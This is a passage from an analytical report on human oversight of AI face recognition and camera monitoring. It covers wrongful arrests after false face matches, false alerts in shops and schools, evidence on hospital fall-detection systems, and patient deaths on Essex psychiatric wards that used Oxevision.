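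Argueta and colleagues tested how the size of the database affects this error. They used police photographs of African-American men and removed the culprit's own pictures, so that the software's first candidate was always innocent. They put that candidate in a line-up with five fillers, who stayed the same whether the database held 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. With larger databases, witnesses made more wrong identifications and were more confident in them. The British custody database is almost 800 times as large as the largest one in the experiment.

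Part of the effect comes from the fillers, which were only the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-photograph gallery. The innocent suspect could therefore stand out as the best likeness. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects*, an experiment with 8,925 people, found that witnesses are more likely to pick a suspect who stands out. Police could choose fillers who look more like the suspect, but when everyone in the line-up looks nearly the same, witnesses also find it harder to recognise a guilty suspect. A better solution is to find other evidence before holding the line-up, as guidelines for American psychologists recommend and Indiana law now requires.

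An officer or shop employee who has only seen the footage adds even less, because they have the same picture as the software and no memory of the event. Police can also steer a witness towards the candidate, and the identification then mainly reflects what the police already believed.

### Alarm fatigue and remote sitters

Reviewers of police alerts learn to expect a match, but staff on a ward where false alerts outnumber real falls by hundreds to one learn to expect a false alarm. After many alerts that needed no action, people respond less to new ones, which is called alarm fatigue. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, only one alert in 410 was real, so a nurse who assumed that every alert was false would be right 99.8% of the time.

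The French trial measured how officers handled video alerts, though on streets instead of wards. At the Cannes film festival, officers left 31% of the alerts unattended, and none of those they dealt with required anyone to go to the scene. Only one officer handled alerts at a time, so we can't tell how many went unattended because of fatigue and how many because of lack of time. In either case, officers would have missed a real emergency among the unattended alerts.

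Hospitals have much longer experience with bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient gets up and often use pressure sensors instead of cameras. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, cite meta-analyses and a later randomised trial in which heavy use of these alarms did not reduce falls. Alarm fatigue is one possible reason. Another is that the patient is already getting up when the alarm sounds, so even a nurse who responds at once may arrive too late.

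A remote sitter can filter out false alerts before they reach the nurse, and can speak to the patient immediately. In the studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, each sitter watched between 6 and 15 patients. A sitter who looked at 15 video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, would leave every patient unwatched for 28 seconds in every 30. With six patients, the gap would be ten seconds. Software that directs the sitter to a patient who may need help could help a good deal, provided it doesn't raise alerts too often.

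Sitters also create work for nurses. In two of the studies, sitters in acute care gave patients 1.2 to 10 spoken reminders per shift and called a nurse 7 to 11 times. If these figures are per patient, a sitter with 12 patients would intervene at least 98 times in a 12-hour shift, or about once every seven minutes. A brain injury unit reported a similar total of 95 per shift. While the sitter is talking to one patient, nobody may be watching the others. The counts don't show how many of the calls were necessary, and a hospital would need to know that to judge whether nurses will keep responding.

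In some hospitals with cameras, no sitter watches the screens, and nurses glance at them between other tasks. None of the care homes in the review had staff dedicated to watching. In these places, staff notice an incident on camera only if the system alerts them or they happen to be looking at the screen.

On a ward, automation bias can lead staff to take the absence of alerts as a sign that patients are safe. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searched medical X-rays less when they had an automated aid and little time. A nurse who similarly shortens a round because there have been no alerts will take longer to find the falls that the system misses. Alarm fatigue can also weaken the same nurse's response to alerts on the same night.

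### Conditions for an effective check

Checking works best when the reviewer has information the software didn't use. A tattoo, a person's height or proof that a suspect was at work can rule out a look-alike, whereas looking again at the same two faces often can't. If reviewers have only the faces to compare, several independent opinions are better than one. Towler and colleagues averaged the ratings of two or three experts who had worked alone, and the result was about as accurate as the laboratories' joint answers. Combining people with networks gave scores between 92% and 99%.

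The reviewer's judgement has to stay independent of the software's result. In Hua and Mueller's experiments, participants decided before they saw the system's answer, but many then changed their decisions, sometimes for the worse. A police force should therefore hide the score and the ranking, record the reviewer's first answer and take no action on a match if the reviewer disagrees. It also needs to mix in some pairs that the software did not match, because a reviewer who receives only matches knows the software's result even when the score is hidden. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into candidate lists to measure reviewers' errors at work, and known false matches would serve the same purpose.

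Extra viewing time mainly helps people who are trained to compare faces. In one test, forensic examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds to view each pair of faces, but did clearly better when they had 30. With the system's help, Hua's untrained participants scored 77.6% with two seconds and 79.8% with ten. A force that wants careful feature-by-feature comparison has to train people for it and give them as much time as they need.

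Reviewers also need the authority to reject a match or to say that they can't tell. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 9.1% of Towler's comparisons, and super-recognisers in 0.3%. But authority alone is not enough, since the participants in all these experiments could reject any match and still accepted many false ones. Ward staff likewise need the authority to have a detector adjusted when it keeps raising false alerts. Cannes got better results after it moved its cameras and raised its thresholds, which the officer at the screen could not have achieved by checking more carefully.

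## Wrongful arrests and other harms of false matches

At least 17 people in the United States are publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after false face matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes police use of the technology and represents several of those arrested, keeps the fullest list. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in April 2026, named 14 people. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July in one of its lawsuits, counts 15. Neither includes Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky or a Florida man known as "Nick", whose cases bring the total to 17.

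Most of the lower counts of wrongful arrests are older. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) repeats a Washington Post count of at least eight. The Federation of American Scientists gives at least nine as of March 2026, although 11 of the ACLU's cases were public by then.

The true number is unknown, partly because cases take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. A bank investigator had told one Maryland police force that face recognition had identified her, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Some defendants never learn that software played a part in their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database. Others can't prove that the match was wrong. Willie Lynch, whose case is not among the 15, was arrested in Jacksonville in 2015 over a $50 drug sale.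 He says the software identified the wrong man, but the ACLU says prosecutors never gave him enough evidence to challenge the match.

Some claims of a false match are disputed. A Detroit woman named Crutchfield sued after six officers arrested her in front of her children, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that they had not used face recognition in her case. The case isn't on the ACLU's list either.

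### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In spring 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to defraud banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on a fake card, and their software returned a picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The picture came from social media, according to her lawsuit (*Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, ABC News, 2026).

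West Fargo police gave her name to Fargo's detectives at their request. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo police had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. The detectives also assumed that the card was the one used in their own case, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

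Better software might not have prevented this. If the card carried a real picture of Lipps, the software identified the face correctly, and the mistake was assuming that the person holding the card was the person pictured on it. West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

Fargo's detectives sent their case to prosecutors on 2 June, according to the police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026). On 1 July a judge issued a warrant and authorised extradition. Lipps was in custody from 14 July to 23 December, first for 108 days in Tennessee and then for 54 in North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. The false lead may not account for all of that time. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo's assistant chief said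 that officers in Tennessee had arrested her for a probation violation, and that it was unclear how much of the delay there was due to extradition.

Fargo police say they learned only on 5 December that she was in jail. A week later her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence in her favour, and she was free 11 days after that. The evidence included bank records that existed before the detectives asked for a warrant and that put her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

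Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that her build, face and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the footage, and that she lost her home and car while in jail. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged errors and banned his detectives from using other forces' face recognition. Unit commanders must now approve and track every search, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Zibolski told KFGO (2026) that he had found no malice but "maybe a lack of knowledge". He defended the warrant, saying that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case.

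### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The ACLU's complaint for Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, gives one side's account of the investigation. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that police searched with these photographs, although they could have used the video itself.

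A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arranged the search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct, and it would mean little if the next candidate had scored 92%. The ACLU found no sign that the investigating officer asked how many candidates there were or how they scored. Florida's shared database, which the sheriff's office can search, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, enough to contain close look-alikes of almost anyone.

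The table lists what the officer learned, according to the complaint, and whether he told the judge who signed the warrant.

| Date | What police learned | In the warrant application |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | The restaurant's manager calls the suspect a regular customer | No |
| 15 December 2023 | The search gives a "93% match" | Yes |
| 15 December 2023 | Dillon says by phone that he lives in Fort Myers, has never been to the town and has a scar from hairline to nose | No |
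| 10 January 2024 | The manager picks Dillon from six photographs | Yes |
| 12 January 2024 | Number-plate readers in the county did not record either of his vehicles over three days | No |

Some of the omitted facts matter more than others. Guilty people also deny crimes, and a driver can miss the plate readers or borrow a car. But Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, so it is very unlikely that he was a regular customer. The manager's two statements therefore conflicted, and the judge learned of only one. Police also never showed the photographs to the girl or asked McDonald's for its mobile order records, which the ACLU believes could have identified the man.

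Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but clearing his record took nearly a year. The Jacksonville Beach police and the sheriff's office declined to comment for ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said that its results "are never 'matches'" and that the officer who treated one as grounds for arrest was solely to blame. The Pinellas office was originally a defendant, but the amended complaint no longer names it.

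### Porcha Woodruff in Detroit and a street stop in London

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. They had run a facial recognition search on footage of a woman at a petrol station, and the victim had then picked Woodruff from a photo line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the footage was not, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but police still held Woodruff for 11 hours.

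The prosecutor's office told Fortune (2023) that the warrant was "appropriate based upon the facts" and that it dropped the case because the victim did not come to court. The pregnancy is strong evidence that the match was false, although the dismissal was not an official finding that it was. Detroit police are known to have made two other arrests of this kind. Their facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, after policy changes and a legal settlement, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

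A false match in London had milder consequences. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station. Thompson says officers asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him even though he showed them identification. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost.

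Thompson could at least dispute the match on the spot, but a live system can still cause a wrongful arrest if officers trust the alert more than the person's documents.

### Evidence that police could have checked

In each American case in the table, evidence against the match was available before the arrest or soon would have been. The details come from the ACLU's two accounts and the sources already named.

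| Person | Evidence against the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Bank records from Tennessee | 162 days, possibly in part for another matter |
| Kimberlee Williams | Social media posts from Oklahoma, and another person's name on a fraudulent cheque | Six months |
| Nijeer Parks | An alibi, and DNA and fingerprint tests that police didn't wait for | Ten days |
| Michael Oliver | Tattoos covering both arms | Three days |
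| Robert Dillon | A home 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was a regular | Overnight |
| Porcha Woodruff | Visible pregnancy | 11 hours |

Police usually checked the match after the search, but often by comparing faces again. In more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. In others, an officer compared the pictures. Such checks tend to repeat the software's mistake, but asking where the matched person was on the day of the crime could have exposed it.

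Five of the 15 people lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime, which should have been a warning. A search of the whole country will usually find look-alikes who live far away. Fargo and its surroundings have less than 0.1% of the US population, so if look-alikes are spread evenly across the population, fewer than one in 1,000 lives there. Some fraudsters travel, so living far away doesn't rule a suspect out, but it is a good reason to ask for bank or phone records before requesting a warrant.

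These cases may make it seem that police ignore clear evidence more often than they do, because a person with a good alibi is more likely to be cleared and to find a lawyer willing to sue. Someone who was at home alone in the same town may be unable to show that the match was false, and so may never appear on a list of wrongful arrests.

Detention can last much longer than in these cases. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in St. Louis after a facial recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

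### The Osorio ruling

Fargo's argument that a judge had approved the warrant relies on the judge having known how police identified the suspect. In November 2026 a federal court in Kentucky considered what happens if a judge isn't told. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

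ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe that Osorio's warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified him.

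The detective had argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. This is the test for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from many lawsuits over their work. Meredith denied the detective immunity at this stage.

When a court decides whether to dismiss a case early, it generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that the detective did anything wrong. He denies wrongdoing and can still contest those claims as the suit continues. Other federal courts don't have to follow the decision, but lawyers for Dillon or Lipps could cite it. It is especially relevant to Dillon, whose central complaint is about what the officer left out of the warrant application.

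### Further cases in Jacksonville

Dillon's case is one of at least three recent cases involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car that turned out to be stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card, according to Atlanta Black Star. Face recognition led police to Jalil Richardson, a father of ten in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent about a month in jail there and 50 days in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

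Richardson told Action News Jax that investigators never properly checked whether he had been in Florida (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, 2026). He lost his job, car and home, according to Gizmodo.

In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported the case of "Nick", a 38-year-old whose arrest cost him $45,000. A court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should also have been expunged remained.

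The sheriff's office calls face recognition "one tool among many" and says line-ups and witnesses provide further confirmation, according to Gadget Review. This defence is weak if the witnesses saw a line-up built around the software's candidate, as the ACLU says happened to both Dillon and Richardson. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the failures on police treating candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

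### Searched, followed and banned in shops

A false match in a shop rarely leads to jail, but shop staff have less training than police and no judge reviews what they do. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff confronted customers after false matches, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company had installed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, used poor-quality pictures and trained its staff badly.

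In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. The regulator alleged that false alerts were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. It also said the system had flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Rite Aid could have detected some of these errors from the times and locations of the alerts, because nobody can be in distant cities within minutes. The company settled without a trial and disputed the allegations, saying it had tried the technology in only a limited number of stores.

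In 2024, during a trial of face recognition, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua, New Zealand, mistook a Māori woman for a banned shoplifter and told her to leave. The company blamed human error.

A match can also be correct and still harm an innocent person. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains stores in Manchester, England, removed a woman after face recognition alerts. The system had recognised her, but a store had put her on the watchlist over toilet paper she had paid for. Tests of an algorithm can't reveal this kind of error, because they don't check whether people belong on the watchlist. A shop can add people without telling them and without any criminal charge, so they may learn of the accusation only when staff confront them in front of other customers.

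### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Software that doesn't identify anyone can also lead police to stop an innocent person. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's weapon-detection software, running on the school's cameras, mistook the bag of crisps he was holding for a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him.

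The school district's security staff looked at the picture, correctly saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. A human check protects people only if its result reaches everyone who received the alert. A system could avoid this problem by sending the alert to the school only after a reviewer had confirmed it, but this would cause some delay if the gun were real.

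Omnilert said its system had worked as intended because it had flagged a possible threat for people to verify quickly. That describes the software's role fairly, but the alert still put a teenager at risk of being shot.

### Arrests and missing children credited to face recognition

Police credit face recognition with many more arrests than the 17 known to be wrongful. New York's police made 2,878 arrests using it in the first five years, or about 576 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in a year with live facial recognition. These figures are good evidence that the technology often helps police find people they are seeking, especially when someone is wanted on a warrant and officers can confirm the person's identity immediately.

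These arrest counts are weaker evidence of how many crimes facial recognition solves. An arrest may not lead to a conviction, and the arrests of Lipps and Dillon would both have counted as successes on the day they were made. If 1% of New York's arrests had been of the wrong person, 29 would have been wrongful, more than all the known cases in the country, and the total would be the same. The counts also include arrests that police would have made anyway, perhaps later, by other means.

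Matches may be easier to verify in searches for missing children, because relatives can confirm a child's identity. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if only a small share of those matches were correct, the families involved would benefit greatly. But judging the system would require knowing how many of the children went home and how many matches were wrong. The federation also cites 68 trafficking suspects whom the FBI and a child protection charity identified or arrested in 2023, but it does not establish how many of those cases depended on face recognition.

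Dividing the 17 wrongful arrests by the thousands of credited ones would not give an error rate, because the two totals cover different places and periods. Police also count successes soon after they happen, while errors become known through lawsuits and journalism, often years later. A police force could measure its own error rate by following a random sample of its searches to their outcomes, including those where officers questioned someone and then dropped the matter.

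## Camera monitoring of patients: measured effects and deaths after missed checks

A camera system that alerts staff only after a patient has fallen can detect every fall on a ward without preventing any. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that patients will be safer. To measure safety, researchers have to compare how often patients come to harm with and without the system.

### Falls in Korea, Italy and Malaysia

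Three recent studies made this comparison for software that monitors hospital beds and alerts nurses. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a South Korean ward for cancer and blood diseases. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) follows patients on medical and cancer wards in Bergamo, Italy. *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on a six-bed stroke unit in Malaysia.

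| | Korea | Italy | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Same ward before and after installation | Monitored and unmonitored beds over the same three months | 30 monitored patients and the whole ward a year earlier |
| Falls with the system | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Falls without it | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days with it | 1.017 | 2.84 | Not given |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days without it | 1.286 | 6.65 | Not given |
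| Author affiliated with the manufacturer | Yes | None listed | Yes |

The Korean hospital installed ceiling cameras in eight shared rooms in January 2022. Lee and colleagues compared 2020–2021 with 2023–2024, leaving out 2022, when staff were getting used to the system. They matched 3,002 admissions from each period by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay. The fall rate was 21% lower with the cameras, a difference of three falls that could easily be due to chance. The unadjusted estimate was compatible with anything from a 64% lower risk to a 41% higher one. A study would need about 16 times as many patient-days to have a good chance of detecting a true reduction of 21%.

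The matching also left an important difference in fall risk between the groups. On a standard scale, 140 of the monitored admissions scored as high risk, compared with 36 of the earlier ones. When the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, the estimated risk of falling was a third higher with the cameras, but the range was even wider, from 46% lower to more than three times as high. The adjustment is also unreliable because more than a fifth of the admissions had no risk score. Six falls with the system and four without it caused injuries, which is too few to interpret.

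Two other factors could have hidden a benefit or created a false one. The hospital counted falls from incident reports, so cameras may have revealed falls that nobody would have reported before. The earlier period also included the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed visiting and how patients moved between wards.

The Korean system's design is another reason to expect it to prevent few falls. It alerts nurses when a patient is lying on the floor, sitting on it, squatting or bending at the waist. The first two usually mean that the patient has already fallen. Such an alert can bring help sooner, but the study had no data on how quickly nurses arrived. In a test by Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, the system detected 99.7% of fall images. The results did not include specificity, the share of images without a fall that set off no alert, which matters because a system that raised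 an alert for every image would have detected 100% of fall images.

The Italian system alerts nurses earlier, for example when a patient moves their legs out of bed, walks away from it or stays in the toilet longer than a preset time. The fall rate was 57% lower in monitored beds, but with only 20 falls in total the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Staff had put higher-risk patients in the monitored beds, so a fair comparison has to adjust for risk. After adjustment, the reduction was 79% and highly significant.

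The adjusted figure is much less certain than it looks. The statistical model estimated the effects of ten characteristics from 20 falls, but a common rule of thumb is to have about ten falls per characteristic. The model also scaled its margins of error by a factor that is too small when nearly all observations contain no falls. As a result, its range for the unadjusted result was too narrow. It put the fall rate in monitored beds at 25% to 72% of the rate in other beds, while a direct calculation gave 12% to 124%. The result is still encouraging, because the monitored group had fewer falls for its size even though it included a larger share of high-risk patients. Gervasi and colleagues have planned a year-long study to test it.

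In all five falls from monitored beds, the Italian system had sent an alert, but the nurses could not get there in time. Better software could have prevented these falls only by raising the alerts earlier.

Danial and colleagues report an 83% reduction in falls in Malaysia, but they compare six falls among all of a ward's patients in 2023 with one fall among the 30 patients who agreed to monitoring in 2024. The ward admitted 737 patients in 2024. If it admitted about as many in 2023, roughly 0.8% of them fell that year, compared with 3.3% of the monitored patients. The study offers no evidence that monitoring helped, and one fall is far too few to suggest that it was harmful.

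The Malaysian alerts were nevertheless fairly precise. The system raised 1,439 alerts, of which staff attended 732 and found 67 to be false. The study reports a false alert rate of 4.7%, which counts every unattended alert as correct. Among attended alerts, the rate was 9.2%. Precision can be this high because the system detects patients getting out of bed, which half of the patients did at least 19 times, rather than falls, which are rare. Detecting such a frequent event also produced about 48 alerts per patient, and staff left nearly half of them unattended.

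Lee and colleagues also review studies of remote sitters, who can act before a patient stands up. In one hospital, falls decreased by 14% after sitters began watching by video. In another, falls with injuries decreased by 39%, but total falls did not change. The approach that seems the most promising was used in a third hospital, which combined sitters with software that alerted them to changes in a patient's centre of gravity, and reported 59% fewer falls.

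None of the three studies in the table assigned patients to monitoring at random. In the randomised trial mentioned earlier, bed and chair alarms did not reduce falls. Camera alerts could also come too late to prevent a fall if nurses are far away. A hospital group could measure the effect of cameras much better by installing them on randomly chosen wards first and comparing those wards with the ones still waiting.

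### What Oxevision measures

Psychiatric wards in England use cameras for more than preventing falls. Staff must regularly check that each patient is safe, sometimes every 15 minutes through the night. Oxevision, an infrared system that about half of England's mental health trusts use, can help with these checks. Laura Cozens, a mental health nurse and head of patient safety at the manufacturer, Oxehealth (renamed LIO in August 2025), described how the system works in evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2025).

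To measure a patient's pulse and breathing, a staff member first watches up to 15 seconds of clear video and confirms that the right person is in the room and is still. The software then freezes the picture and puts coloured patches over the areas it will measure. The staff member must check that the patches are on the patient's body. The movement of an air mattress can look like breathing, and a patch on the mattress would show that the software had confused the two. The system may have difficulty with scars, tattoos or tremors.

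Each average on the system's 24-hour trend chart requires at least 75 seconds of good signal within five minutes. The chart is linked to a room rather than a named patient, so it could show the pulse of somebody else who was alone in the room. Staff can't use the averages as standalone measurements.

In July 2024, staff on one Essex ward, Grangewater, opened the measurement function 17,550 times, or about 566 times a day. They got a pulse or breathing rate 7,884 times and neither in the other 55% of attempts. Cozens said that the software displays a reading only when its confidence is high enough, and that only the trust could explain the pattern. Each attempt also gave staff access to clear video for up to 15 seconds. If they had watched for the full time at every attempt, they would have seen 73 hours of footage from patients' bedrooms that month.

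### When Oxevision raises an alert

Oxevision notifies staff about a patient's location and activity at two levels. A warning silently turns the room's tile on the staff screen amber. An alert turns it red and plays a recorded voice. Staff can then look at up to 15 seconds of blurred video, go to the room, or reset the alert. Each trust chooses which events trigger a warning or an alert and how long they must last. In Essex, an alert sounds when a patient has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes.

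The camera does not film inside the bathroom, so this alert works as a timer. It goes off when the patient has been out of the camera's view for three minutes, and a member of staff then has to go and check whether the patient is well. A patient who became dangerously ill while lying in bed might not set off any alert, because the alerts do not respond to pulse or breathing. The system records no sound and does not recognise who is in the room. Moving the furniture by as little as half a metre may make some alerts unreliable, such as the one for leaving the bed.

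### Evidence on self-harm and other incidents

The manufacturer says studies consistently link the system to less self-harm and fewer falls, assaults and restraints. Its best-known figure, a 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms, comes from research with links to the company. The percentage alone doesn't show how many incidents it is based on, since a drop from nine to five and a drop from 900 to 500 are both 44%.

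Counting only bedrooms is a bigger problem, because patients may harm themselves elsewhere. Suppose a ward had 50 incidents in bedrooms and 20 in other places one year, then 28 and 30 the next. Bedroom incidents would have fallen by 44%, but the total by only 17%. A trust therefore needs figures for the whole ward, and for comparison wards too, because a ward may install cameras after an unusually bad year and improve the next year anyway.

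Most of the research consists of evaluations by the trusts that use the system, as the company acknowledges. These evaluations can show whether the equipment works and what staff think of it. They are weaker evidence of its effect on safety, because the trusts are judging their own decision to pay for the cameras, and other changes on the ward may explain an improvement.

Cozens also told the inquiry that one unnamed organisation had recorded 1,774 incidents in 26 months, about 68 a month, in which the system helped staff respond before a patient came to serious harm. Some of these responses may well have saved lives, and studies of average rates can overlook them. But staff can't know what would have happened without the alert, and someone might have found many of these patients on the next round. Estimating how many patients avoided serious harm because of the system would require a comparison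 with similar wards that don't use it.

The campaign group Stop Oxevision, a network of current and former patients, disputes the company's reading of the evidence. The group's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) links to a statistical critique. According to that critique, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) found no statistically significant association between the system and four of five measures of patient safety. This means that the company's claim of consistent benefits is too strong, though it does not prove that the system has no effect.

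North East London NHS Foundation Trust's July 2025 review also found the evidence too weak. The Lampard Inquiry has asked its own health statisticians to examine the research that the company and the Essex trust rely on.

### The death of Morgan-Rose Hart

Morgan-Rose Hart, 18, was a detained patient on Chelmer ward in Harlow, Essex. Staff found her unresponsive in her bathroom on 6 July 2022, and she died in hospital six days later. The times in the table come from the coroner's report, *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023).

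| Time on 6 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:06 | Staff make the last physical check |
| After 14:06 | Staff record further checks that the security footage contradicts |
| 15:31 | Someone resets the bathroom alert |
| 16:20 | Staff find her unresponsive |
| 16:27 | Paramedics arrive |

The trust required staff to check on the patient in person after a bathroom alert. Nobody did so for about 50 minutes after the reset, by which time she had gone more than two hours without a physical check. Staff tried several times to take her pulse and breathing rate through the system but got no reading because she was in the bathroom, as the amber tile on the screen showed.

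The alert was reset on a device labelled "display 01", the label Cozens gave for the fixed monitor in the nurses' office, but the coroner could not establish who reset it. Staff had been borrowing each other's security passes, and a visitor the trust could not identify had a pass that opened the office. The jury found that Hart died by misadventure and that neglect contributed to her death.

The jury also found that staff did most of her routine observations through Oxevision and made little attempt to talk to her. She felt they did not have time for her. Hayes was concerned that some staff were using the system instead of seeing patients in person, and that the trust had no clear plan to make sure staff answered bathroom alerts properly.

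### The death of Elise Sebastian

Elise Sebastian was 16 when staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, Essex, on 17 April 2021. She died two days later. Her care plan required staff to keep her in sight whenever she was in her bedroom. A camera recorded her going in alone at about 18:10, and staff found her at about 18:29 (Hayes, 2026, *Elise Sebastian*).

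That is 19 minutes, but the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports that the inquest was told of 28 minutes alone and of a muted alert. The coroner's report does not confirm the muting. It describes a dispute over whether staff could mute the monitor in the office or turn its volume down, and establishes only that a doctor had turned it down in an unrelated incident.

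The ward was one of the first in the trust to get Oxevision, and poor Wi-Fi coverage stopped the system from working correctly. Managers had told staff to keep watch on the fixed monitor until engineers solved the problem, but staff did not do this. Some staff had no training in the system. The project board knew of the fault but did not ask why it was receiving no incident reports about it.

The ward also had too few staff to carry out its checks. The person responsible for observations had to make about 66 an hour, or one every 55 seconds. The observation forms still had entries for 18:10 and 18:20, which placed Elise in the communal area, although the camera had recorded her entering her room. The jury found that four things probably caused her death: poorly conducted observations, low staffing, false records and her access to her room in an isolated part of the ward. It too concluded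 that neglect had contributed.

### Software errors, staff failures and false reassurance

The two deaths had different combinations of causes. In Hart's case, the software worked as designed, and a more accurate algorithm would have made no difference. It detected that she had been in the bathroom too long, raised an alert, displayed her location and gave no reading when she was out of the camera's view. Staff then reset the alert, did not go to the room and recorded checks that had not happened.

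Poor Wi-Fi on Elise's ward could stop the portable tablets from receiving information. The coroner's report does not establish that this fault blocked an alert that evening. Staff were supposed to be watching her continuously, so her safety should not have depended on an alert.

False reassurance is harder to prove because it depends on what staff were thinking. The best evidence for it in Hart's case is that staff kept trying to check on her through a screen. A failed reading could have worried them, but staff will come to see failures as normal if readings fail as often as they later did on Grangewater ward, which the same trust runs. Frequent failures, like frequent false alerts, can therefore make staff less likely to notice a dangerous one.

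The inquests also can't show whether the cameras made such deaths more or less likely overall. Staff on wards without cameras miss checks and falsify records too. Inquests examine deaths that followed unanswered alerts, and the company collects examples of alerts that brought staff in time, so neither provides a fair sample of all alerts. A trust could take a random sample of alerts from its own logs to find out how often and how soon staff went to the room.

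The logs do not currently record whether anyone saw the patient after a bathroom alert. They list the alert as "resolved" once someone has reset it. Since early 2025, trusts have been able to require staff to log in before resetting an alert. This would help to identify who reset it, provided staff do not share logins as they shared passes in Essex, but it would not prove that the person went to the room.

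The Malaysian system comes closer because it turns off an alert only when the camera recognises a staff uniform at the bedside, and it records the time. Staff can't falsify this record by pressing a button in the office. The software could still mistake a visitor for a nurse, and a nurse who enters the room might not look into the bathroom. But a trust could at least measure its response times automatically.

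Cameras can also expose false records. The timings from Oxevision contradicted the observation forms for Elise, but the trust's investigation after her death missed this. Hayes found that the trust had not followed up the falsification. About 15 months later, staff falsified records again on the day they found Hart unresponsive. If the trust had compared a few forms with the camera's data each week, it could have discovered the practice before the first death or between the two.

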